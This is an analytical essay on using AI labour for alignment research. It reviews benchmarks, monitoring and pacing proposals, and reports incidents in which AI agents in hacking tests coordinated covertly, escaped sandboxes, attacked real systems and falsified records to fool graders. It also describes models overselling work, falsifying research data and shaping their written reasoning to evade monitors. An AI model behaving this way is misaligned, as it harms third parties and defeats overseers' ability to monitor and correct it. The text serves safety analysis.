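Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower kind of judgement in *SoundnessBench*, namely whether an experiment could answer its own question, however interesting that question is. They extracted 1,099 research plans from papers submitted to a major machine learning conference and removed the results. Using the conference reviewers' soundness scores, they labelled 641 plans as sound and 458 as unsound. Twelve models then judged the plans.

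On average, the models approved 92% of the sound plans but also 74% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the unsound plans, but also only 36% of the sound ones. If both kinds of plan were equally common, the models would have judged about 59% of them correctly with the ordinary instructions and 58% with the strict ones. The stricter instructions changed how often the models approved plans but did not make them any better at telling sound plans from unsound ones.

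Some models did better. GPT-5.4 was right about 70% of the time on the same measure with ordinary instructions, but it rejected every plan under the strict ones. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 69% with the strict instructions. These models are several months old, and nobody has published results from the same test for the newest ones.

The reviewers had seen whole papers, including the results, so some plans may look sounder than the final work was. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans without the results. The models still approved 65% of the plans that these researchers judged unsound.

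A model with approval rates like these is a poor filter for ideas produced in bulk. Suppose one plan in ten is sound, and a model approves 92% of the sound plans and 74% of the others. Only about 12% of the plans it approves will be sound, barely more than the original 10%. An agent that can run an experiment quickly may not need a better filter, because it will soon find out whether the idea worked. A weak filter would waste much more effort on experiments that take months or whose results need interpretation.

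### Why a score makes such a difference

Outside alignment, models also seem better at designing experiments than at deciding what to study. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing power they needed to match the best human expert's score. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, so the test measured only how well the models chose experiments and drew conclusions from them. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the expert, but the estimate is uncertain enough that its real advantage might be small. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models could design better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly could not choose better questions.

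The experiments suggest that AI systems and human researchers both do badly when they have to judge ideas without testing them. The agents did well when they could try an idea, see its score and try again. Models did badly in the TASTE and SoundnessBench tests, where they had to decide without trying anything. Human researchers, proposing one-shot fixes for alignment failures, did worse than the agents on all seven failures. On three of them, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general capabilities. The safety researchers in the TASTE study agreed on very little until they had talked it over.

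Wen and colleagues saw the same effect in the agents themselves. When they had Claude prepare a long list of specific ideas in advance, the agents made much less progress, because many ideas that sounded sensible turned out not to work. They suggest that trying many different ideas may substitute for "research taste", the ability to sense which ideas are promising. That seems right for problems with a reliable score, but it doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks in a safety assessment. A developer who tries many interpretations of an ambiguous experiment has no score to identify the correct one.

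A good score can also be a poor guide to how useful a model is. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own capability index. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says that one of these models solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, and that it seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one person's assessment, but a model like that would do much better in the first two studies than in a job where nobody can write down the goal.

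### Using the results to train agents for fuzzy tasks

Anthropic has a plan for moving from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones. It chose weak-to-strong generalization as the agents' first problem partly because a method that worked across many subjects could then be used to train better researchers. For example, people would label research plans as well as they could, and a stronger model would learn from those labels with the new method. If the method worked, the model would judge plans better than the people who labeled them, and it could then help with other alignment work that is hard to check.

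The plan makes sense because agents would use the part of alignment research they are good at to improve the part they are bad at. However, its methods must work on unfamiliar tasks, and the evidence that they do is mixed. The best method recovered only half as much of the gap on code as on maths, another method made the student worse on code, and the one trial on a large model found no clear gain. The researchers could see these failures because they had the correct answers. On a fuzzy task nobody can calculate a PGR, so a method that made a model worse might go unnoticed.

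Several of the agents' methods also need the student's own judgements to be good, because they combine the teacher's labels with those judgements or favour labels that fit patterns inside the student. One of them failed on code for this reason. Most models' judgements of research proposals seem to be little better than chance, which would give such methods little useful information. However, a low score does not prove that the knowledge is missing. Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, and several models did better without a distracting question, so training might draw out judgement that the test did not detect.

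A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that the main problem is mistakes in the labels. In the April experiment, the teacher was a small AI model, and nothing in particular would have led the student to imitate its mistakes. On fuzzy tasks the teachers would be people, whose mistakes will be systematic if the undetected-errors argument is right. If safety researchers consistently overrate a certain kind of evidence, a model could learn this preference perfectly and appear to perform very well. None of the experiments tested a method against mistakes of that kind.

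Baig and colleagues suggest using TASTE as an independent test for training methods meant to improve research judgement. It could show whether a model has matched experts, but not whether it has surpassed them, which is the aim of weak-to-strong generalization, because it would count a model's disagreement with the experts as an error even when the model's judgement was better. TASTE is also too small to detect an improvement of a few percentage points.

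A fairer test would use predictions that experiments can later check. Researchers could ask people which of two training methods will work better, train a model on their guesses, and then run both methods. They could make the questions harder until people's guesses were systematically wrong, and see whether the model still did better than the people it learned from. Chen and colleagues propose training models to forecast the results of experiments, though mainly to avoid wasting computing power on bad ideas. A weak-to-strong method that passed this test in several areas of research would be much more credible as a way to train agents for fuzzy tasks. Researchers would still have to assume that it works for questions no experiment can safely settle, such as how the next model will behave when it has a real chance to take power.

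## What systems in use show about supervision

AI companies already use AI systems to build, train and monitor other AI systems. The records of this work include situations that no experimenter planned. But they rarely include a fair comparison, and nobody has a list of right answers to check them against.

### AI systems that build and check other AI

By mid-August 2026, coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Until June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. These figures measure running time rather than results, and the company does not expect overall progress to speed up by as much. Agents write code, solve technical problems and monitor training runs, but do very little high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had to step in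 at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set the research priorities and decide whether to deploy a model.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which very good engineers had overlooked, and missed the other two-thirds. This estimate is unusually informative because people already knew about the bugs and could count how many the reviewer missed.

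Some of Anthropic's other figures are harder to interpret because Claude did the scoring. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by a copy of Claude, rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Anthropic also collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. That copy could see how each session had turned out, which should have helped, but a judge that misses the same errors as the model will tend to overrate its work. In the TASTE test, where human experts set the standard, most models did no better than chance.

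AI does much of the supervision during training too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that one of the two main kinds of alignment training usually has an AI judge whether a model's actions fit a set of written principles or preferences. He says this can work very well on average but can fail in situations the training did not cover.

AI monitors also watch models at work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitors that read the actions and written reasoning of Astra, the company's new flagship model, whenever it uses tools inside the company, including during training. The monitors can alert a person, who can stop the work. OpenAI used Astra's less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor when it tested how well monitors understand what Astra is doing.

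Parts of the bootstrapping strategy are therefore already routine. But these reports do not compare any model with a similar one supervised only by people, so they cannot show how much AI supervision helped.

### How reliable the models are as research workers

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, and others have complained that models oversell unfinished work. Such complaints are good evidence of what problems people run into, but not of how common those problems are, because users can report only the exaggerations they notice.

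Developers can measure false claims by giving models impossible tasks, since any claim of success must then be false. The company figures that Bowkis and colleagues quote, including GPT-5.5's 29% rate of false claims, come from such tests. Most everyday tasks are possible, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower.

In alignment research, though, nobody knows in advance which problems an agent can solve. Suppose an agent solves every problem within its ability and falsely claims to have solved 29% of the others. If half of the problems are within its ability, about 78% of its claims of success are true. If only one in ten is, the figure drops to 28%.

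Newer models misbehave less often. In OpenAI's tests, the newer model, Astra, misrepresented its coding work about a quarter as often as Sol. When a warning blocked them from finishing a task, Sol tried to get around it 64% of the time and Astra 19%. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking exercises with a tempting shortcut outside the permitted target. Sol made a serious attempt at the shortcut 55% of the time, and Astra never did.

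A system that never misbehaves on one test may still do so on another. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra through its own simulated hacking exercises, in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and the Institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

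The results on research tasks are more directly relevant to automated alignment research. The Institute found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being instructed to. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave models a simulated research project on the welfare of AI systems. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36 of 100. Apollo cautions that the low rates of misbehaviour it found are not substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, mentioned in about half of the samples that it might be under evaluation.

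The improvement from Sol to Astra is weak evidence that misalignment doesn't have to build up from one generation to the next. But OpenAI changed much of the training, from the early data to the scoring, so the comparison cannot show how much of Sol's misbehaviour would have carried over if AI systems had trained the next model by themselves.

Astra is also harder to monitor. Monitors rely heavily on the reasoning that models write before they answer, and Astra is much better at controlling that reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. When the reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) long, Astra followed the rules 61% of the time, Sol 16% and GPT-5.5 2%. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in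 its reasoning, then answered correctly.

That question was easy, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a difficult task. When OpenAI instructed Astra to commit sabotage and hide it, a sensitive monitor that could see Astra's reasoning and actions caught almost every attempt. The monitoring system in daily use did less well, and sometimes gave a case too low a priority to alert the security team.

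### Attacks on real systems during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave one another messages, got online, and broke into the research systems of OpenAI and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot".

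The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The cheating on impossible coding tasks followed the same pattern, but these agents were much more capable and their actions had real victims.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. OpenAI's scoring program checked only the answers, but the agents believed it would also read the records of their actions and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They therefore looked for ways to falsify the records, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators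 examined contained small falsified passages.

The agents were trying to fool a program rather than people, but people depend on the same records to find out what agents have done. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. This is a bad sign for any plan to have copies of a model check one another's work, because the copies might cooperate instead.

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem earlier. An agent left the first message on 12 May, during training, and an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some unauthorised internet access later that month. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using the message board but decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Engineers rebuilt the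 affected system, which incidentally erased the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Three days later another alert prompted OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected its own agents to the attack, almost ten weeks after the first message. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the early July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The company had already received useful warnings but failed to connect them, so more monitors alone would not have fixed the problem.

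Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, also during hacking tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it on. One model stopped when it identified its target as real, although reruns suggest that this was luck. Another identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

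Anthropic initially concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. It changed its mind in September, after researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but had little effect on its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence without what came before were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. It found no sign that the models had other goals or tried to hide their actions, so they were not scheming.

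Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught this kind of behaviour. New monitors that can block an action before it happens did so reliably. But a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. This is a real example of an overseer adopting a mistake from the system it oversees. It might help to have some monitors review the actions and evidence without the model's explanation, since copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence better when they saw it in isolation.

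Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that incidents similar to OpenAI's but less severe have happened across the industry.

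### How much the monitors missed

These are only the incidents that people found, so they don't show how much oversight missed. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set in which models had also had internet access. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

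Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Ecologists use a similar approach to estimate animal populations, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked. The usual formula multiplies the sizes of the two catches and divides by the overlap. Anthropic's earlier search found three of the incidents and this one found all four, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3, or 4 incidents.

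This is reassuring, but the numbers are very small and the formula assumes the two searches missed incidents independently. AI agents ran the first search and Claude did most of the judging in the second, so both could have missed an incident that such models tend to excuse.

A fall in the number of detected failures can also mean that the monitor missed more of them, not that there were fewer. OpenAI simulated how Sol and Astra would handle 54,218 coding tasks taken from its employees' past work. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. Assuming no false alarms, if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's cases, there were about 91 in all. Astra could have misbehaved just as often if the monitor caught only 37% of its cases.

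The monitor plausibly missed more of Astra's misbehavior than Sol's, because it relied on the models' written reasoning and Astra's tends to reveal less. But this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference in flags, since Astra also did better on tests that looked directly at its actions. Astra probably misbehaves less than Sol, though the improvement may be smaller than the drop in flags.

Developers can estimate how much a monitor misses by planting failures for it to detect, as OpenAI did when it instructed Astra to commit sabotage. This works only for the kinds of failure they think to plant. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict its incidents, partly because none included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed signals about whether it was real. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used what it had learned to improve its monitors, then used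 them to re-examine old training records. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

The incidents can also make misbehaviour look more common than it is. They happened during hacking exercises with the normal safeguards switched off, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. They are still strong evidence that current models can do these things without anyone asking them to, and that a company can miss it for months.

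### Mathematics, where a program can check the answer

In mathematics, people can already verify results from AI that they could not have found themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three preprints a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

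Lean is a proof checker. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. It can do this without understanding why the proof works or being able to find one. It would reject a step with the wrong sign, however convincing the surrounding argument looked.

People still have to confirm that the formal theorem matches what they meant, but this is usually much easier than following the proof. For example, anyone who knows what a prime number is can understand the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how Astra helped to prove this, improving on the previous best figure of 240.

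With a checker like this, it hardly matters how much more capable the AI is than the people using it. The checker also makes Leike's plan to generate ideas in bulk practical in mathematics. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The failed attempts used computing power but did not make the checked proofs less reliable.

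Roughly 400 of the manuscripts had no proof code, so checking them means reading the arguments. The three withdrawals in a day set a minimum for the number of errors but don't establish an error rate. But mathematicians have advantages that alignment researchers often lack. They usually agree about whether a step is valid once somebody points to it, and a single counterexample can refute a claim. A wrong theorem also does little harm while people look for the mistake.

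Some alignment research is similar, in that agents can try to raise a PGR score, make an experiment run faster or prove a theorem about debate. The Decoder describes a comparable division of labour in scientific software, where people decide what counts as success and agents write the code. In one project, a researcher built a test with separate training and validation data for a program that assembles genomes, and GPT-5.5 then made the program run nearly 15% faster on real human data.

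Lean could also check a proof about an alignment method, but it couldn't check whether the proof's assumptions are true of a real AI system. Nobody has written the broader judgements in a safety assessment as formal statements that Lean could check.

It was hard to establish whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation, even though Anthropic had a full record of what the model wrote and did, could rerun it any number of times, and could examine its internal activity. Anthropic later revised the explanation it had published, and it describes the evidence from the model's internal activity as weak. Predicting what a more capable model will do in a situation nobody has seen is even harder.

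A good theory of how models extend what they learn to new situations would make alignment more like mathematics, because researchers could derive predictions and test them. Pachocki says no satisfactory theory exists and people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He also says current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. AI will therefore probably become very good at the parts of alignment research that a program can check, and only much later become reliable at the rest.

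## What the strategy means for existential risk

Bootstrapping could lower existential risk by producing far more safety research than people could do alone. It could also raise the risk, because the same AI labour can build dangerous systems sooner, and because people who expect AI to solve alignment later may take less care now. Which effect is larger depends on what companies use AI labour for and how much time they leave for checking the results.

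### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes a race between a capability loop, in which AI labour makes AI more capable, and a safety loop, in which AI labour makes more capable AI safe to use. Bootstrapping lowers existential risk only if the safety loop outpaces or restrains the capability loop. It can outpace the capability loop by raising the level of capability that people can handle without losing control, or restrain it by making people better at recognising danger and holding back.

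Suppose, for illustration, that the capability of the best systems doubles every six months, and that the level people can handle doubles every nine months but starts four times higher than the systems' capability. The systems become too capable to handle after three years. If developers stop improving capabilities for the first six months while safety work continues at the same pace, that point is delayed by 18 months, to four and a half years. But if AI is still too weak to help during the stop, and the manageable level rises so slowly in those months that it would take three years to double, the delay is only nine months.

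Amodei made a similar argument about timing in September 2026. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. Carlsmith is less sure that people should wait to slow down, because an early slowdown might make a later one easier. Governments and companies would have practised coordinating and set up some of the necessary institutions.

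The safety loop includes much more than alignment research. Carlsmith's examples include using AI to secure computer systems, watch for rogue AI activity, speed up vaccine development, and design chips that reveal whether their owners are keeping to an agreement. Some of this work is easy to check. For instance, a program can verify a proof that software is secure, no matter who wrote the proof. Such work would leave a misaligned system with fewer ways to escape or do damage, so bootstrapping could reduce the risk somewhat even if the chain of oversight later broke.

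However, the loops are hard to separate, and a company can sincerely believe that it is feeding the safety loop while mostly feeding the other one. Pachocki writes that progress on alignment has usually been closely tied to general progress in AI. RLHF, for example, was an alignment technique that was also key to making the first AI assistants useful. He also thinks the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other people's AI, though he warns against using that argument to excuse recklessness.

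### A period when AI can help but not take over

Carlsmith points out that different kinds of safety work might have different "sweet spots", the hoped-for periods when AI can help a great deal but cannot yet take power. For example, AI might be able to help countries negotiate and enforce an agreement before it can do first-rate alignment research. If so, the best early use of AI labour might be to gain more time for that research.

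The period might end gradually. Carlsmith describes people's vulnerability as a matter of degree. It depends on how many ways AI systems have to take power, how easy those ways are, and how many systems would need to cooperate. People are safer if taking power would require most AI systems to conspire than if a single system could do it alone. But the need for many systems to cooperate is weaker protection than it sounds, given that hundreds of copies of OpenAI's models joined the attack on Hugging Face.

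Some people think AI will be either unhelpful for alignment research or unsafe until people make radical progress on alignment by themselves. Carlsmith understands the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to hold a stronger view, that even today's human researchers are not up to the job. They think humanity would first have to enhance human abilities, probably during a long global pause in AI development. If either view is right, bootstrapping mostly raises the risk, because AI would still help build more capable AI while producing safety work that only looked good.

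Carlsmith thinks this is too pessimistic on current evidence. He says that giving up on AI labour now would mean giving up the most powerful tool available, and also the most dangerous. He accepts that if alignment research has to rely on human labour while capabilities research does not, people will probably lose control unless they can hold capabilities back for a long time.

### Deferring to AI systems

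At some point AI systems may work so fast that people can no longer take part in most decisions without falling far behind. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is about how to hand work and decisions over to AI systems. Deference can be partial, with people relying on AI for some tasks and still doing or checking others. With full deference, people would have no reliable way to stop the AI systems if they turned out to be seriously misaligned.

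Redwood Research thinks it is safest to defer to systems only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research and strategy. More capable systems are more likely to be scheming, harder to oversee on any given task and better placed to take power. There is also less need for the extra capability, because systems about as capable as the best human experts could work more than 30 times as fast, so each copy would do about two and a half years' work in a month. These first systems would only have to align successors somewhat more capable than themselves, not a superintelligence, and decide whether to build those successors at all.

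Even so, the AI systems would have to meet demanding conditions. They must not be scheming, and they must accept correction from an agreed group of people or human institution, which would keep control of long-term questions such as how to govern the world. They must do good work on open-ended, conceptually confusing problems when nobody can check the results. They must also foresee safety problems and make sensible strategic choices with little feedback, including when to advance capabilities.

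The last few conditions are a particular problem for a plan based on minimum capability. AI systems may be able to automate most AI research well before they have good judgement about messy questions, and nearly all the models in the TASTE test were at chance at comparing research proposals. By the time a system's judgement is good enough, its other abilities may be far above the minimum. Redwood Research suggests that people could fill in until later systems are ready, for example by making the strategic decisions.

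The systems would not need to be perfect if each generation improved the next. Redwood Research calls this a "Basin of Good Deference". Systems inside the basin are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. In the simple model of error described earlier, *k* is less than 1 inside the basin. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this exists but much less sure how hard it is to reach. An unwise system might also misjudge whether it was inside the basin and confidently lead its successors in the wrong direction.

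Redwood Research compares the extra work of staying in the basin with the work of improving capabilities. If the next advance takes one month of research and staying in the basin takes the same amount of work, a developer with the same resources needs two months. If staying in the basin takes ten times as much work, the developer needs eleven. A developer one month ahead of its rivals could do the extra work without falling behind in the first case but not in the second, unless its AI systems found ways to gain more time. Redwood Research expects the burden to shrink eventually, partly because staying in the basin depends more on thinking and less on computing power than capabilities research does.

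Redwood Research says that deferring to AI systems in a rush "poses huge risks" and that having more time would be much better. It thinks rushed deference is probably the best option only if nobody can get more time. It also mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, although it considers scheming a large part of the difficulty.

### Whether companies will use AI labour for safety

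The safety loop works only if someone assigns AI labour to it, and companies may not do so when it matters most. AI becomes really useful for safety research at about the same time as for building better AI. A company that moves half of its agents to safety research bears the whole burden, while everyone shares the benefit. It may also fear that a less careful rival will take the lead. Carlsmith lists a shortage of time and political will among his practical worries about the strategy.

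Pachocki describes the same pressure from inside a company. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier, though he does not necessarily think greatly accelerating AI research is right for the research community as a whole. If his counterparts at other companies reason the same way, every company could accelerate even though all of them would prefer not to. The earlier Superalignment team never received anything close to its promised share of OpenAI's chips, even though much less depended on those chips then.

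Some recent evidence points the other way. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has delayed a major training run, and Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says it is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. These are real sacrifices, but moving some people is different from promising safety work a share of the AI labour that will soon do most of the research.

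Outsiders currently have little way to check such a promise. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI does, how well people oversee their agents, and how they allocate their computing power. The computing power figures would be the most direct evidence of which loop a company is supporting. They would need agreed definitions, because otherwise a company could count almost any work that makes a model more reliable as safety research.

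A company's leaders may intend to follow the strategy carefully and still fail. In *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023), Raymond Arnold argues that moving slowly and carefully annoys people, and that employees who don't believe in the danger will look for ways around the rules. Managers also have to notice subtle signs that it is time to stop, even though noticing them would ruin the company's plans. Then they have to keep the company paused, perhaps indefinitely, while many capabilities researchers wait for something to do. Researchers who disagree with the pause can leave and continue the work somewhere less careful.

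OpenAI's staff ran into the second problem before the Hugging Face attack, when they traced an alert to the agents' message board and let the test continue. The third problem is easier to prepare for. A company could tell its employees in advance what would trigger a pause and what they would work on during it, and it could practise with short pauses.

### Waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes several principles for a law on the most capable AI models. They include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under the speed limit, developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

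Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the rule, which covers only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. The new model can therefore work on safety immediately, which favours the safety loop over the capability loop. But much alignment research also improves capabilities, so the company will have to decide which research the rule covers. It would also be unwise to give a new model important safety research before people have tested it, since a scheming model could do a lot of harm there.

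Anthropic separately delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

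The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these figures are medians, and those for the 60-to-90-day rule in particular are very uncertain.

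Häggström, a mathematician who thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, made a simpler calculation. If AI passes through six more generations before people can no longer stop it, and there is a 14-day wait for each, the waits add up to 84 days, assuming no progress happens during them. In practice the company would keep working with its previous model, so each wait would delay progress by less than 14 days. If a new model would make research *s* times as fast, the delay is 14(1 − 1/*s*) days. For six generations that each made research one and a half times as fast, the total delay would be 28 days, which happens to match the AI Futures Project's four weeks.

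The pretraining delay has so little effect in the model for a similar reason. Anthropic's researchers can keep developing better methods during the six-week delay and use them once the run starts. But the company wanted the delay mainly to improve security and alignment, and a model of when capabilities arrive does not measure whether the delay did that.

Waiting periods may likewise matter less for their effect on the final date than for the time they set aside to check each new model before it helps build another. Fourteen days is short for such checks. Almost ten weeks passed between the first message on the message board used by OpenAI's agents and OpenAI's discovery that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A 90-day wait would have covered that period, but a 60-day wait would not. The comparison is rough, because the first message appeared during training and OpenAI was not investigating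 the whole time.

### Limits on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, rather than on how soon developers can use it. According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

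The proposal does not specify where that limit is, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but a limit that moves whenever safeguards are good enough is only as strict as whoever judges the safeguards. People and Agent N make much the same judgement in a chain of oversight when they decide whether Agent N+1 is safe to deploy.

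OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It accepts that making this documentation as rigorous as the safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models but expects judgements about risk to be contested, given the state of the science. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is measurable.

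Pachocki's suggested yardstick for capability, perplexity, is also a number. Before a language model sees the next piece of text, it gives a probability to each possibility. If *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that always gave the right piece of text a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches some milestone. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes him as accepting that publishing OpenAI's own scores would help its competitors.

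Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed shared measures but has doubts about using perplexity. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the logarithm of perplexity, known as pretraining loss, an excellent research tool. It can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out everything the model later learns through reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning and time to find better ways to train models. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a measure of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning.

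More reinforcement learning could make alignment harder. Pachocki writes that a model with apparently aligned thoughts can learn to bend them towards its goal if developers train it hard enough on very difficult objectives. But he also reports that better pretraining makes models much smarter even without written reasoning, which monitors depend on. A limit on how far pretraining can lower perplexity might therefore keep models easier to monitor, but also give companies a reason to use more reinforcement learning, which is riskier.

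In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that developers could game a limit on perplexity. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to a letter that does occur. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to produce a system able to automate AI research, and that such a system could probably build smarter ones despite the limit.

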